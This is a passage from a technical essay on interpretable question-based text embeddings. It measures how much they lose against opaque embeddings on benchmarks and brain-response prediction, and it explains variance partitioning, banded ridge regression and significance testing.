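| STS12 | 44.75 | 69.21 | 79.09 | 9.88 | 71% |
| STS13 | 52.06 | 80.19 | 89.62 | 9.43 | 75% |
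| STS14 | 54.78 | 73.91 | 85.02 | 11.11 | 63% |
| STS15 | 68.65 | 80.66 | 89.51 | 8.85 | 58% |
| STS16 | 60.59 | 78.30 | 86.61 | 8.31 | 68% |
| STS Benchmark | 54.85 | 82.69 | 89.06 | 6.37 | 81% |
| SICK-R | 57.87 | 78.21 | 82.62 | 4.41 | 82% |
| *Average* | 56.22 | 77.60 | 85.93 | 8.33 | 72% |
| **Retrieval** | | | | | |
| MS MARCO (1% sample) | 29.79 | 62.21 | 90.43 | 28.22 | 53% |
| NewsSpectrum | 23.95 | 32.30 | 82.87 | 50.57 | 14% |
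| ArguAna | 34.25 | 47.75 | 66.15 | 18.40 | 42% |
| FiQA-2018 | 3.99 | 18.63 | 44.84 | 26.21 | 36% |
| NFCorpus | 21.51 | 9.74 | 38.65 | 28.91 | −69% |
| SCIDOCS | 6.79 | 8.67 | 22.98 | 14.31 | 12% |
| SciFact | 47.36 | 32.80 | 74.07 | 41.27 | −55% |
| *Average* | 23.95 | 30.30 | 60.00 | 29.70 | 18% |
| **Clustering** | | | | | |
| Twenty Newsgroups | 8.52 | 40.00 | 51.72 | 11.72 | 73% |
| StackExchange, title and body | 17.64 | 28.22 | 36.72 | 8.50 | 55% |
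| bioRxiv, title and abstract | 4.70 | 34.88 | 39.38 | 4.50 | 87% |
| bioRxiv, title | 3.32 | 31.13 | 37.23 | 6.10 | 82% |
| medRxiv, title and abstract | 11.39 | 31.02 | 33.22 | 2.20 | 90% |
| medRxiv, title | 13.05 | 28.71 | 31.18 | 2.47 | 86% |
| Reddit, title and body | 15.67 | 54.40 | 65.35 | 10.95 | 78% |
| *Average* | 10.61 | 35.48 | 42.11 | 6.63 | 79% |

The answers cover about 72 per cent of the distance on similarity, 79 per cent on clustering and 18 per cent on retrieval. The retrieval figure is an average, and results vary a lot between collections. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, and SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with papers, the bag of tokens scores more than 11 points higher than the answers to 9,614 questions.

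The retrieval share also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Averaging the scores and then dividing gives 18 per cent, while calculating a share for each of the seven datasets and averaging those gives only 5 per cent. The main reason is NFCorpus, where AnglE is just 17 points above the floor, so a shortfall of 12 points becomes a share of −69 per cent. For similarity and clustering, the two methods agree to within a percentage point.

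### What the question layer loses

Sun and colleagues' appendix lists UAE-Large-V1 as the source of both the embeddings that the question classifiers take as input and the AnglE scores. CQG-MBQA and AnglE therefore start from the same vector for each text. AnglE compares these vectors directly, while CQG-MBQA first turns them into answers. Any information that UAE-Large-V1 has already lost is missing from both, so it cannot explain the gap between their scores.

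With a different reference, the gap combines this loss with the difference between two encoders. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, for example, averages 82.31 on similarity, only 4.71 points above CQG-MBQA. That gap is the 8.33 points lost between AnglE's vectors and the answers, minus the 3.62 points by which OpenAI's model trails AnglE. Using the 4.71-point gap to measure the loss from the questions would underestimate it by almost half.

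Several causes could still explain the 8.33-point difference, including missing questions, wrong answers, rounding probabilities to 0 or 1, and weighting every question equally. One of Sun and colleagues' baselines shows that the choice of questions matters a great deal. They wrote 10,654 questions with a prompt adapted from Benara and colleagues and trained classifiers for them on the same encoder. This set has more questions than CQG-MBQA but scores 6 to 13 points lower, averaging 65.20 on similarity, 17.03 on retrieval and 29.02 on clustering.

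Sun and colleagues took AnglE's scores for all but two datasets from the public leaderboard and ran CQG-MBQA themselves, so the settings may have differed. Many embedding models expect an instruction before the text. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), for instance, prescribes one format for a search query and another for a document. If AnglE's leaderboard run used such instructions and the question classifiers received embeddings made without them, some of the retrieval gap would come from this difference.

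### Other floors and references

The share covered depends on two choices that researchers can make in their own favour. This table uses the same CQG-MBQA averages throughout:

| Floor | Reference | Similarity | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of tokens | AnglE | 72% | 18% | 79% |
| Bag of tokens | OpenAI ada-002 | 82% | 17% | 77% |
| Bag of tokens | SBERT | 90% | 23% | 88% |
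| GloVe | AnglE | 64% | 16% | 58% |
| BERT | AnglE | 73% | 39% | 52% |
| Zero | AnglE | 90% | 51% | 84% |

SBERT is a smaller and weaker embedding model than AnglE. Using it as the reference raises the similarity share to 90 per cent, although the answers are the same. GloVe averages one fixed vector per word. BERT, without further training for comparing texts, is worse at retrieval than the bag of tokens, which more than doubles the retrieval share. The last row divides CQG-MBQA's score by AnglE's. This makes CQG-MBQA look half as good as AnglE at retrieval, but a bag of tokens would look 40 per cent as good by the same method.

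The bag of tokens is the most sensible baseline because it is also readable, unlike GloVe and BERT. For retrieval, however, BM25, a formula for matching words, is a stronger readable baseline. Its average score of 47.97 is higher than that of the yes/no answers.

### Why retrieval needs more detail

A question set can separate topics well and still fail at retrieval. Suppose the answers narrow 1,000 documents down to the 20 on the right topic but are identical for all 20. If only one of the 20 is relevant and ties are broken at random, the expected nDCG@10 is

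(1 ÷ 20) × (1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + … + 0.29) = 0.23.

The retrieval score is 23 out of 100, even though the answers exclude 98 per cent of the documents. The same answers could score 100 on a clustering task if the 20 remaining documents belong in the same cluster.

CQG-MBQA's questions are likely to produce such ties. Sun and colleagues designed each question to separate one cluster of texts from the others, which is what clustering needs. But the procedure doesn't reward questions for separating texts within a cluster, and the average cluster has about 1,360 texts. Similarity tasks fall in between, because their pairs range from unrelated to equivalent, and broad questions can order much of that range.

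The datasets roughly fit this explanation. Among the retrieval sets with a positive share, SCIDOCS and NewsSpectrum have the lowest shares. The SCIDOCS task is to find papers related to a given paper. The NewsSpectrum task is to find the article that belongs to a headline, which may depend on names and events that no general question mentions.

Besides lack of detail, another reason may be that a search query and the document that satisfies it are different kinds of text, so they can have different answers even when they match perfectly. Oda and colleagues compare the query "what level is blood pressure too low" with a passage that mentions readings of 90/60. For the question "Is there mention of commonly accepted blood pressure thresholds?", their model answers "no" for the query and "yes" for the passage. Both answers are correct, but they make the two texts less similar. More detailed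 questions could make this problem worse, since a short query will get a "no" to most of them. ArguAna, where the query and the document are both arguments, has one of the highest retrieval shares, which is consistent with this explanation.

### The gap to newer embedding models

AnglE is a 2024 model, and opaque embeddings have improved since then, although not equally on all tasks. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) includes scores on three of the same datasets for the newer models Qwen3-Embedding-8B and NV-Embed-v2:

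| Dataset | CQG-MBQA | AnglE | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | NV-Embed-v2 | Gap to AnglE | Gap to the better newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS Benchmark | 82.69 | 89.06 | 88.50 | 87.19 | 6.37 | 5.81 |
| ArguAna | 47.75 | 66.15 | 75.26 | 68.60 | 18.40 | 27.51 |
| SciFact | 32.80 | 74.07 | 78.56 | 81.23 | 41.27 | 48.43 |

On these datasets, the similarity gap has barely changed and the retrieval gap has grown by 7 to 9 points. The similarity gap would be 12 points if measured against another model in the benchmark, the small version of Jina's v5, which scores 94.83 on the STS Benchmark. That score looks exceptional, because the same model averages 86.9 over ten similarity tasks in *The Embedder's Dilemma* by El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), behind Qwen3-Embedding-4B at 88.8.

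El Assadi and colleagues compared 26 embedding models. The highest similarity average was 88.8, and the highest clustering average was 66.7, from a model called SFR-2. This clustering average is not comparable with CQG-MBQA's 35.48, so the 31-point difference does not show that the clustering gap has grown from 7 points. El Assadi and colleagues used fixed subsets of the MTEB data and a different selection of tasks, and their retrieval test has at most 415 documents to search and counts only whether the top result is right. The similarity averages are more comparable, since seven of the ten tasks are subsets of the ones Sun and colleagues used. If the 88.8 carries over to Sun and colleagues' tasks, the best current models are about three points above AnglE, and the similarity gap is about 11 points.

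Newer leaderboard averages don't solve the problem either. The task list in *ULME* (2026) shows that the current English edition of MTEB uses revised versions of several clustering datasets, while many similarity and retrieval datasets have kept their names. Measuring the current gap on all 21 datasets would require running a new model on the original data, including Sun and colleagues' sample of MS MARCO.

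The classifiers still take their input from UAE-Large-V1, so the 48-point gap on SciFact includes the 7 points by which NV-Embed-v2 beats UAE-Large-V1. The larger gap therefore doesn't show that questions have become worse at capturing content. Measuring the loss from the questions alone would require training the classifiers on NV-Embed-v2's embeddings and comparing their answers with those embeddings.

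### Other interpretable embeddings

Oda and colleagues rebuilt CQG-MBQA with the same encoder but kept more questions per cluster. Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, replaced questions with *anchor texts*. They picked 500 texts that differ as much as possible from each other, and each coordinate is the cosine similarity between the new text and one anchor. With AnglE as the encoder, the results are directly comparable. Both works leave out NewsSpectrum, so the retrieval averages here cover six datasets:

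| Representation | Coordinates | Similarity | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQG-MBQA, original | 9,614 yes/no | 77.60 (72%) | 29.97 (19%) | 35.48 (79%) |
| CQG-MBQA, rebuilt | 16,419 yes/no | 79.28 (78%) | 30.93 (22%) | 38.16 (87%) |
| LDIR | 500 graded | 82.82 (90%) | 46.68 (71%) | 38.67 (89%) |
| AnglE | 1,024 graded | 85.93 | 56.19 | 42.11 |

The two CQG-MBQA versions have similar average scores, but their scores on individual datasets differ by up to 8 points. The rebuilt version scores higher on ArguAna (55.57, up from 47.75) and lower on SciFact (25.16, down from 32.80). A difference of a few points between two question sets on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that one set is better.

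LDIR's retrieval share of 71 per cent shows that a representation with fewer coordinates than AnglE can keep most of the information needed for retrieval. Part of LDIR's advantage comes from its graded values. When Wang and colleagues set the 25 highest values to 1 and the other 475 to 0, the average score on similarity tasks fell from 82.82 to 75.87, slightly below CQG-MBQA's.

LDIR's coordinates are also harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues computed its values for a note about a lung cancer patient with chest pain, and one of the three highest-scoring anchors was a horoscope for the star sign Cancer. LDIR scores well partly because an anchor can reflect many features of a text at once, but this also means a reader can't tell which feature produced a value.

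Tang and colleagues' own method, QIME, has 8,855 medical questions and comes in two main versions. One trains a classifier for each question. The other skips the answering and sets a coordinate to 1 if the question is among the 256 selected for their similarity to the text, with a penalty for questions that resemble each other. The reference is MedEmbed, the medical encoder that computes these similarities:

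| Biomedical task | Bag of words | QIME, answered | QIME, matched | MedEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, 5 datasets | 19.84 | 43.61 (96%) | 44.90 (101%) | 44.58 |
| Retrieval, 6 datasets | 20.14 | 32.15 (41%) | 41.10 (72%) | 49.37 |
| Similarity, 1 dataset | 68.78 | 61.88 (−38%) | 79.66 (60%) | 86.99 |

The matched version is much better on retrieval and similarity, but a 1 no longer means "yes". For the lung cancer patient, one of the top three questions is "Is there evidence of a bacterial infection affecting heart valves or cardiac tissue?". No infection appears in the note, so the correct answer is "no". The question ranks highly because it is about hearts and disease. In effect, this version uses questions as anchor texts, so its scores should be compared with LDIR's. The figures to quote for a representation made of answers are 96, 41 and −38 per cent.

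Medical questions seem to help. CQG-MBQA averages 41.07 on the same clustering datasets and 26.40 on retrieval, both lower than the averages for QIME with answers. The medical ontology accounts for only part of the difference, since removing it from the question-writing step lowers QIME's average by 0.70 points on clustering and 1.21 on retrieval.

The similarity row needs more caution because its dataset, BIOSSES, has only 100 sentence pairs. A correlation of 0.80 from 100 pairs has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.86. El Assadi and colleagues checked the difference between two systems by resampling the test data 10,000 times and recalculating the difference each time. In their study, the best language model led the best embedding model by 0.3 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 3.1, so the lead could be chance. QIME's matched version led MedEmbed by 0.32 points on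 clustering, which could also be chance.

If the higher score isn't due to chance, it still doesn't contradict the rule that a function of an embedding can't contain more information than the embedding, because the V-measure depends on how much of that information a clustering algorithm can use. LDIR with SBERT as its encoder also scores higher on clustering than SBERT itself, averaging 39.36 compared with 38.87.

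## Testing what the embedding adds once the answers are known

None of the scores so far comes from a predictor that had both the answers and the embedding. Similar scores can therefore hide different contents, as with the message queues. *Variance partitioning* reveals such differences for numerical targets. It takes three regressions on the same training texts:

1. Predict Y from the answers A.
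2. Predict Y from the embedding Z.
3. Predict Y from A and Z together, joined into one longer list.

We then compute R² for each regression on the same held-out texts and subtract:

unique variance of Z = R²(A,Z) − R²(A)

unique variance of A = R²(A,Z) − R²(Z)

shared variance = R²(A) + R²(Z) − R²(A,Z).

The unique variance of Z estimates the linearly usable version of the missing information I(Y;Z|A), as a share of the target's variance.

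Suppose readers have rated how persuasive some texts are, and the held-out scores are R²(A) = 0.30, R²(Z) = 0.34 and R²(A,Z) = 0.38. Suppose also that readers disagree so much that no predictor could score above 0.50, a limit called the *noise ceiling*.

| Part of the variance | Calculation | R² | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the embedding explains it | 0.38 − 0.30 | 0.08 | 16% |
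| Only the answers explain it | 0.38 − 0.34 | 0.04 | 8% |
| Shared | 0.30 + 0.34 − 0.38 | 0.26 | 52% |
| Explainable, but neither explains it | 0.50 − 0.38 | 0.12 | 24% |

The embedding adds 0.08 to the answers, but the predictive gap is only 0.04 because the answers also add 0.04 to the embedding. If classifiers on Z produced the answers, Z already contains what the answers add, and the classifiers made it easier to use, as with the sarcastic comments.

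### Two partitions with named properties

In real data too, two sets of features can score almost the same but capture different information. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) had four language models rate the words of spoken stories from 0 to 6 on 65 named properties, such as colour, pain and happiness. They used the ratings to predict the brain responses of seven listeners, and compared them with 35 yes/no questions from a later version of QA-Emb. The average correlation, as a share of the noise ceiling, was 0.184 for the properties, 0.178 for the questions and 0.202 for both together. The joint model did better than either separate model for every listener, so each set captures something the other misses.

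Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, compared the same properties with an opaque embedding from LLaMA2-7B, a language model. The squared correlation was 0.028 for the properties, 0.039 for the embedding and 0.039 for the two combined. The embedding uniquely explained 0.011 of the variance, and the properties only 0.0007. The gap between the embedding's score and the properties' score is a good measure here of what the named properties miss, because the embedding also explains 98 per cent of what they explain.

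However, the embedding covers 256 to 512 preceding words, while the models that rate the properties are given only ten. As Kolling and Toneva point out, some of the 0.011 may come from this longer context. To measure only the effect of the representation, A and Z must be based on the same text. Squared correlations are also more lenient than R², and even give positive scores to predictions that go the wrong way, since a correlation of −0.1 becomes 0.01.

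### Shared variance can be negative

The overlapping circles that researchers often use to draw the partition are misleading when the predictors are correlated, as Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen (2025) show in *Variance explained by different model components does not behave like a Venn*. In one of their examples, the first predictor explains half of the target's variance, the second explains none, and the two together explain all of it. The shared variance is then 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, which overlapping circles cannot represent.

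Question sets can produce the same pattern. Suppose the target is a writer's anger, and the graded answer to "Is the writer angry?" rises equally with anger and with the length of the text. The embedding encodes only length, which is unrelated to anger. A predictor given both can subtract the effect of length from the answer and recover the anger exactly. The embedding's unique variance is then 0.5, although it has no information about anger on its own. A large unique variance for Z therefore doesn't prove that a question is missing, because Z may just be correcting errors in the answers.

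### A separate penalty for each block

If the joint regression fits badly, all three parts are wrong. Each point of R² lost lowers both unique variances by a point and raises the shared variance by a point. Ordinary ridge regression makes such a loss likely because it applies a single penalty λ to all features, while thousands of embedding coordinates need a large penalty to prevent overfitting and a few dozen answers need only a small one.

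Suppose the answers' unique variance of 0.04 in the example comes entirely from one question. Its correct weight is 0.2, and it is uncorrelated with all the other coordinates. (The question and the target both have a variance of 1, so the question contributes 0.2² = 0.04.) With n training texts, ridge regression multiplies this weight by n ÷ (n + λ). If n is 1,000 and the embedding requires a λ of 3,000, the weight falls to 0.05, and the question contributes

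2 × 0.2 × 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.0175.

The joint R² drops from 0.38 to 0.358, which lowers the unique variance of A from 0.04 to 0.018 and that of Z from 0.08 to 0.058, even though the regression used the embedding perfectly. A smaller λ would restore the question's weight, but the regression would then overfit the embedding, which also lowers the joint R².

*Banded ridge regression* solves this by giving each block its own penalty. It minimises

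sum of squared errors + λ_A × (sum of squared weights on A) + λ_Z × (sum of squared weights on Z).

One can get the same result by dividing each block by the square root of its penalty and running ordinary ridge regression with a penalty of 1. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) uses this method with 18 candidate values per penalty, which gives 324 pairs for two blocks. It picks the pair by cross-validation, fitting the model with each pair on part of the training data and comparing the pairs on the rest.

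The equivalence also shows that, with a single penalty, the outcome depends on the units. In an embedding of 1,024 numbers scaled to a length of 1, a typical coordinate is about 0.03. An answer with a 5 per cent yes rate has a standard deviation of 0.22, so the embedding needs weights about seven times as large for the same effect and is penalised more heavily. Standardising every coordinate removes this disadvantage, but the choice of λ then depends mostly on the embedding because it has so many more coordinates.

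Separate penalties can greatly improve prediction. Nunez-Elizalde, Huth and Gallant, in *Improving predictive models using non-spherical Gaussian priors*, used two blocks, one describing motion and the other objects and actions, to predict the brain responses of three people watching films. The joint model predicted poorly with one penalty and far better with two. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of the advantage to cross-validation, which can give a useless or redundant block such a large penalty that the block effectively drops out.

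Kolling and Toneva used ordinary ridge regression for their joint model, so their 65 properties shared a penalty with thousands of embedding coordinates. This could make the estimates of unique variance too low for both the properties and the embedding. A reviewer in *Open reviews* (2026) asked for a banded fit, which gives each feature set its own penalty, in a brain study that compared 35 questions with language model embeddings.

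Adding a third representation, such as a bag of tokens, raises the number of regressions from three to seven. For larger numbers of representations, Dupré la Tour and colleagues recommend fitting a single joint model and splitting its R² according to how much each representation contributes to the predictions.

### Predicting the residuals

Another way to test what Z adds is to predict Y from A, subtract the predictions from Y, and then use Z to predict what is left, called the *residuals*. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes this approach in brain research. Unlike variance partitioning, it underestimates what Z adds if A and Z are correlated.

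Take one answer A and one embedding coordinate Z, both with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and let

Y = αA + βZ + noise.

We can split Z into ρA, which the answer predicts, and the rest, Z̃ = Z − ρA, which has a variance of 1 − ρ². After the regression on A, the residual of Y is βZ̃ + noise. The embedding therefore adds

β² × (1 − ρ²).

If we predict the residual from the whole of Z, however, the ρA part is useless and acts as noise in the input. The best weight is then β(1 − ρ²) instead of β, and the variance explained is only

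β² × (1 − ρ²)².

With a correlation of 0.8, this is 36 per cent of the correct value, so an added 0.08 would look like 0.029.

The remedy is to regress A out of Z as well, by predicting each coordinate of Z from A and keeping only the residual Z̃. According to the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, regressing the residual of Y on Z̃ gives the embedding the same weights as the joint regression. But the theorem holds only for regressions without a penalty and only on the data used to fit them.

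With a penalty, the regression predicts Z from A too weakly, so some shared content stays in the residual. Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings*. In people reading stories, features of word meaning predicted activity in the visual cortex, although this area should respond to what the words look like. Accounting for 26 letter counts removed most of this spurious prediction, whichever method they used. When they accounted for 4,028 visual-motion features instead, residuals from ridge regression left the most spurious variance and variance partitioning left the least. In their simulations, where the true unique variance was known, variance partitioning slightly overestimated it and the residual methods tended to underestimate it, with larger errors for ridge regression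 than for regression without a penalty.

Dropping the penalty creates a different problem if we use residuals from the training texts. With m questions and n texts, the regression on A absorbs about m ÷ n of the noise in Y. With 800 questions and 1,000 texts, the residuals keep only a fifth of the noise. With 1,000 questions they are zero, leaving the embedding nothing to predict. In-sample residuals can also overstate what the embedding adds. An embedding of 500 random numbers will explain about half of the residual variance in the 1,000 texts used to fit it. To avoid both errors, we should compute each text's residuals with regressions fitted on other texts, and score the final prediction on texts that none of the regressions used.

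*World Properties without World Models* (2026) adds two controls when it regresses simple word vectors out of a language model's activations. One removes a random part of the activations with the same variance, to test whether any removal of that size would have the same effect. The other repeats the removal with the word vectors assigned to the wrong items. For a question set, the second control would give each text another text's answers.

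Variance partitioning is the simpler test, but residuals provide a new embedding, Z̃, that can be used in other tasks. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) uses residual embeddings this way and limits the method to linear tasks, because the subtraction removes only what a linear function can predict. Training an extra channel alongside the answers is another way to get a new embedding.

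### Negative values and interactions

The unique variance on new data can be negative if the joint model overfits, as can the difference between two log losses. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) reports a value of −0.004, or −8.2 per cent of the explained variance, for a model's responses to prompts about reasoning. Banded ridge regression makes this less likely, but *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) notes that a block can improve predictions on the validation data and still worsen them on the test data.

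Negative estimates should stay in the results. If the true value is 0 and the estimates are −0.02 and 0.02 equally often, they average 0, but replacing the negative ones with 0 raises the average to 0.01.

A linear predictor misses interactions between answers, which makes the embedding's contribution look too large. Suppose patients return to hospital exactly when they are both frail and living alone, and the question set asks about each separately. If the two answers are independent and each is "yes" half the time, a linear predictor reaches an R² of 0.67. An embedding with a coordinate for the combination adds the other 0.33, even though the two answers already determine who returns.

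To check for this, we can add the products of all pairs of answers to both the answers-only model and the joint model, as a block with its own penalty. If the embedding's unique variance falls from 0.08 to 0.03, the other 0.05 was already available from pairs of answers. This works for 35 questions, which have 595 pairs, but not for the 9,614 questions of CQG-MBQA, which have 46 million. A model based on decision trees is more practical for large sets.

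The linear result is still worth reporting, because, as Dupré la Tour and colleagues argue, it tests what a representation states explicitly.

### Estimating the noise ceiling

Estimating the ceiling requires repeated measurements of the same texts. We treat each measurement as a reproducible signal plus independent noise. If two readers rate every text, only the signal makes their ratings correlate, so the correlation c between them is the signal's share of the variance in one rating. The R² ceiling for the average of k ratings is

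k × c ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c).

With c = 1/3 and two ratings per text, this gives the 0.50 from the example.

Kolling and colleagues collected human ratings of their 65 properties for words with and without context. Without context, the agreement between single ratings was 0.40, which gives the average of eight ratings a ceiling of 0.84 for R² and 0.92, its square root, for the correlation. The language models' ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.73, which is 80 per cent of the ceiling for the correlation. The corresponding R² is 0.53, which is 63 per cent of its ceiling, so it's important to say which scale a percentage refers to.

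The ceiling is very uncertain when each text has few ratings. If two readers rate 100 texts and their ratings correlate at 0.33, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.15 to 0.50. The ceiling for their average could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.66, so the embedding's unique variance of 0.08 could be anywhere from 12 to 31 per cent of the explainable variance. The R² values don't depend on the ceiling, so they should appear next to any percentage.

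The uncertainty becomes a bias when researchers keep only targets with a high estimated ceiling. Kolling and Toneva analyse only brain locations with an estimated ceiling above 0.4. With few repeats, a location whose estimate is too high by chance is more likely to pass this threshold, and dividing by that estimate makes the explained share too low.

### Labels instead of numbers

For categories, held-out log loss replaces R². Let L₀ be the loss of a model that only knows how common each label is, and L_A, L_Z and L_AZ the losses with the answers, the embedding and both:

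added by Z = L_A − L_AZ

added by A = L_Z − L_AZ

shared = L₀ − L_A − L_Z + L_AZ.

If the log loss is 1 bit with neither input, 0.70 with the answers alone, 0.66 with the embedding alone and 0.62 with both, the embedding adds 0.08 bits beyond the answers, the answers add 0.04 bits beyond the embedding, and 0.26 bits are shared. The usual predictor is logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. It needs separate penalties for the same reason as ridge regression. Accuracy is a poor substitute for log loss because it ignores improvements that don't change the predicted label. If the embedding raises the probability of the correct label from 0.6 to 0.9, accuracy stays the same while the loss falls by 0.58 bits.

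Label noise also limits these scores. If annotators split 90–10 on every text, no predictor of a single annotator's label can get the expected loss below 0.47 bits. A predictor can therefore explain at most 0.53 of the initial 1 bit, and the embedding's 0.08 bits are 15 per cent of that.

### Testing whether the added part differs from zero

A *bootstrap* test estimates how much the result depends on which texts happen to be in the test set. For log loss it works as follows:

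1. Fit the answers-only model and the joint model on the training texts, and leave them unchanged from then on.
2. For each test text, subtract the joint model's loss from the answers-only model's loss.
3. Draw a new sample of the same size from these differences, with replacement, and compute its average.
4. Repeat the third step 10,000 times and take the range of the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

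If the whole interval is above zero, the embedding adds something that the answers-only model lacks. Suppose the differences average 0.08 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.6. With 500 test texts, the interval is about 0.03 to 0.13. With 100, it is about −0.04 to 0.20, so the embedding may add nothing. For R², each round draws texts instead of differences and recomputes R² for both models on the same draw.

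When texts come in groups, we should draw whole groups. If a test set has ten notes per patient, for example, we should draw patients rather than notes, because notes about the same patient are not independent. We must also split the texts into training and test sets before resampling, or copies of one text can end up in both. Because the models stay fixed, the interval leaves out the variation from the training data. We can check that variation by repeating the analysis with different splits.

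Kolling and Toneva use a permutation test instead. They break the link between predictions and brain responses 1,000 times, moving whole blocks of time to preserve the similarity of neighbouring moments, and recompute the partition each time. This gives the unique variances expected if neither representation predicted anything. To test the narrower question of whether the embedding adds to answers that do predict the target, one can keep A and Y in place, shuffle only the residual embedding Z̃ across texts, and refit the joint model.

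A positive result can still be tiny. The named properties added 0.0007 to what LLaMA2-7B's embedding explained. This gain was statistically significant and positive for all seven listeners, but it was less than 2 per cent of the joint model's total. A result near zero is hard to interpret, because overfitting in the joint model can hide a real contribution. Before concluding that the embedding adds nothing, we should add a simulated contribution of known size to the target and check that the test detects it.

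## The case of predicting brain responses to stories

QA-Emb, the question set that Benara and colleagues built to predict brain activity, scored slightly below the best opaque embedding they tried. In a later study by some of the same researchers, 35 questions predicted brain responses better than a language model's embedding did. If that result is right, the predictive gap is negative, and using readable questions doesn't reduce predictive accuracy. But the sign of the gap depends on technical choices that have little to do with the content of the questions.

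### How QA-Emb predicts a brain response

Three people listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. The scanner used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. It divides the brain into small cubes called *voxels*, about 100,000 per person. The prediction takes six steps:

1. At each word of a story, answer all 674 questions about the latest ten words.
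2. Resample the answers to the times at which the scanner took an image. The training stories have 27,449 such time points.
3. Add 4, 8 or 12 time-shifted copies of the answers, called *delays*, because blood flow changes several seconds after brain activity does.
4. Compress each image from 100,000 voxels to 100 numbers with *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the patterns across voxels that account for the most variance, and each number gives the strength of one pattern.
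5. Fit a ridge regression to each of the 100 numbers.
6. Convert the predictions back into voxels and correlate them with the measured responses to two new stories, which have 639 time points.

To test the opaque embeddings, Benara and colleagues replaced the yes/no answers with the embedding of the same ten words and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

The questions reach an average test correlation of 0.116. This is about 0.006 (5 per cent) above BERT and about 0.009 (7 per cent) below the best embedding from LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. All the correlations are low, partly because the average includes many voxels that hardly respond to language.

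### The 26 per cent gain over word features

Benara and colleagues also compared the questions with Eng1000, a readable representation whose features record how often a word occurs near each of 985 other words. They report a 26 per cent gain over Eng1000, but the averages in their first table, 0.114 for the questions and 0.097 for Eng1000, give a gain of 18 per cent. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings for Language Neuroscience by Asking LLMs Questions*, the version published at the NeurIPS conference, repeats both the 26 per cent figure and the conflicting averages.

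The appendix suggests why the 26 and 18 per cent figures differ. With eight delays, the questions average 0.116 and Eng1000 averages 0.092, a difference of 26 per cent. The 0.097 in the first table matches Eng1000 with a different number of delays for each listener (12, 4 and 8). The 18 per cent figure is the better one to quote because it doesn't rely on a setting that works poorly for Eng1000.

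Delays matter even more for the comparison with LLaMA:

| Representation | Delays | Listener 1 | Listener 2 | Listener 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 674 questions | 8 | 0.084 | 0.124 | 0.141 | 0.116 |
| Eng1000 | 8 | 0.067 | 0.092 | 0.117 | 0.092 |
| BERT | 8 | 0.080 | 0.108 | 0.139 | 0.109 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, layer 12 | 8 | 0.058 | 0.111 | 0.155 | 0.108 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, layer 12 | 4 | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.150 | 0.121 |

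With eight delays, the questions average 0.116 and beat all 15 LLaMA layers in the appendix, the best of which average 0.111. With four delays, six of those layers average more than 0.116, but the appendix doesn't give the questions' score with four delays. The reported 7 per cent deficit comes from choosing the LLaMA settings by cross-validation, which is the fairer procedure.

This sensitivity is probably due to the size of the embedding. LLaMA-2 7B represents a text with 4,096 numbers, so with 12 delays the regression has 49,152 inputs and only 27,449 time points to fit. The average for layer 12 falls to 0.097 with 12 delays. BERT uses 768 numbers, and its average falls only from 0.111 with four delays to 0.106 with 12. The largest ridge penalty that Benara and colleagues tried was 10,000, which may be too small for LLaMA. Part of the apparent difference in content may therefore be a difference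 in how well the regression works with so many inputs.

### The 35-question model

Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, treat each question as a small theory. For example, the theory that some brain areas respond to language about time becomes "Does the input mention time?". They started with 606 questions, many written by hand and others produced by GPT-4. They then kept 35 by *stability selection*, which repeats a sparse regression on different parts of the training data and keeps the questions it selects most consistently.

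On the original three listeners, the 35 questions reach a test correlation of 0.097, 13.9 per cent above Eng1000. Eng1000's correlation is therefore about 0.085, lower than in the earlier study. The two analyses evidently differ in more than their questions, so the drop from 0.116 to 0.097 doesn't measure how much shortening the list of questions lowered the correlation.

For the comparison with LLaMA, the team added five listeners whose data had not been used to choose the questions. The 35 questions outperformed LLaMA by 12.0 per cent when the models used all the training data, and by about 43 per cent when they used only five stories, roughly 75 minutes. The larger advantage with less data may also explain why LLaMA won in the earlier study. The original listeners have 20 hours of recordings each and the new ones have five, so most listeners in the new average have little data, and a short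 list of questions does best with little data.

Singh and colleagues give these leads only as percentages, which makes them look larger than they are. The reviewer Samuel Nastase estimates from the chart that the 43 per cent lead is an increase in correlation from about 0.015 to about 0.025. These rough values would give 67 per cent, so at least one is slightly off. A difference of 0.01 between correlations this close to zero has little practical value for prediction.

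### What a good score says about the questions

The 35-question model is appealing because each question has a weight in each voxel, so the weights for each question form a map of the brain. For example, the question "Does the input mention a specific location?" has high weights in areas that earlier research had linked to places.

In Nastase's *Open review of Singh, Antonello and colleagues* (2026), one objection is that the prediction score doesn't single out these maps. One can mix the answers to produce different inputs that predict exactly as well. Take two answers, a₁ and a₂, with weights of 3 and 1, and replace them with

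(a₁ + a₂) ÷ √2 and (a₁ − a₂) ÷ √2.

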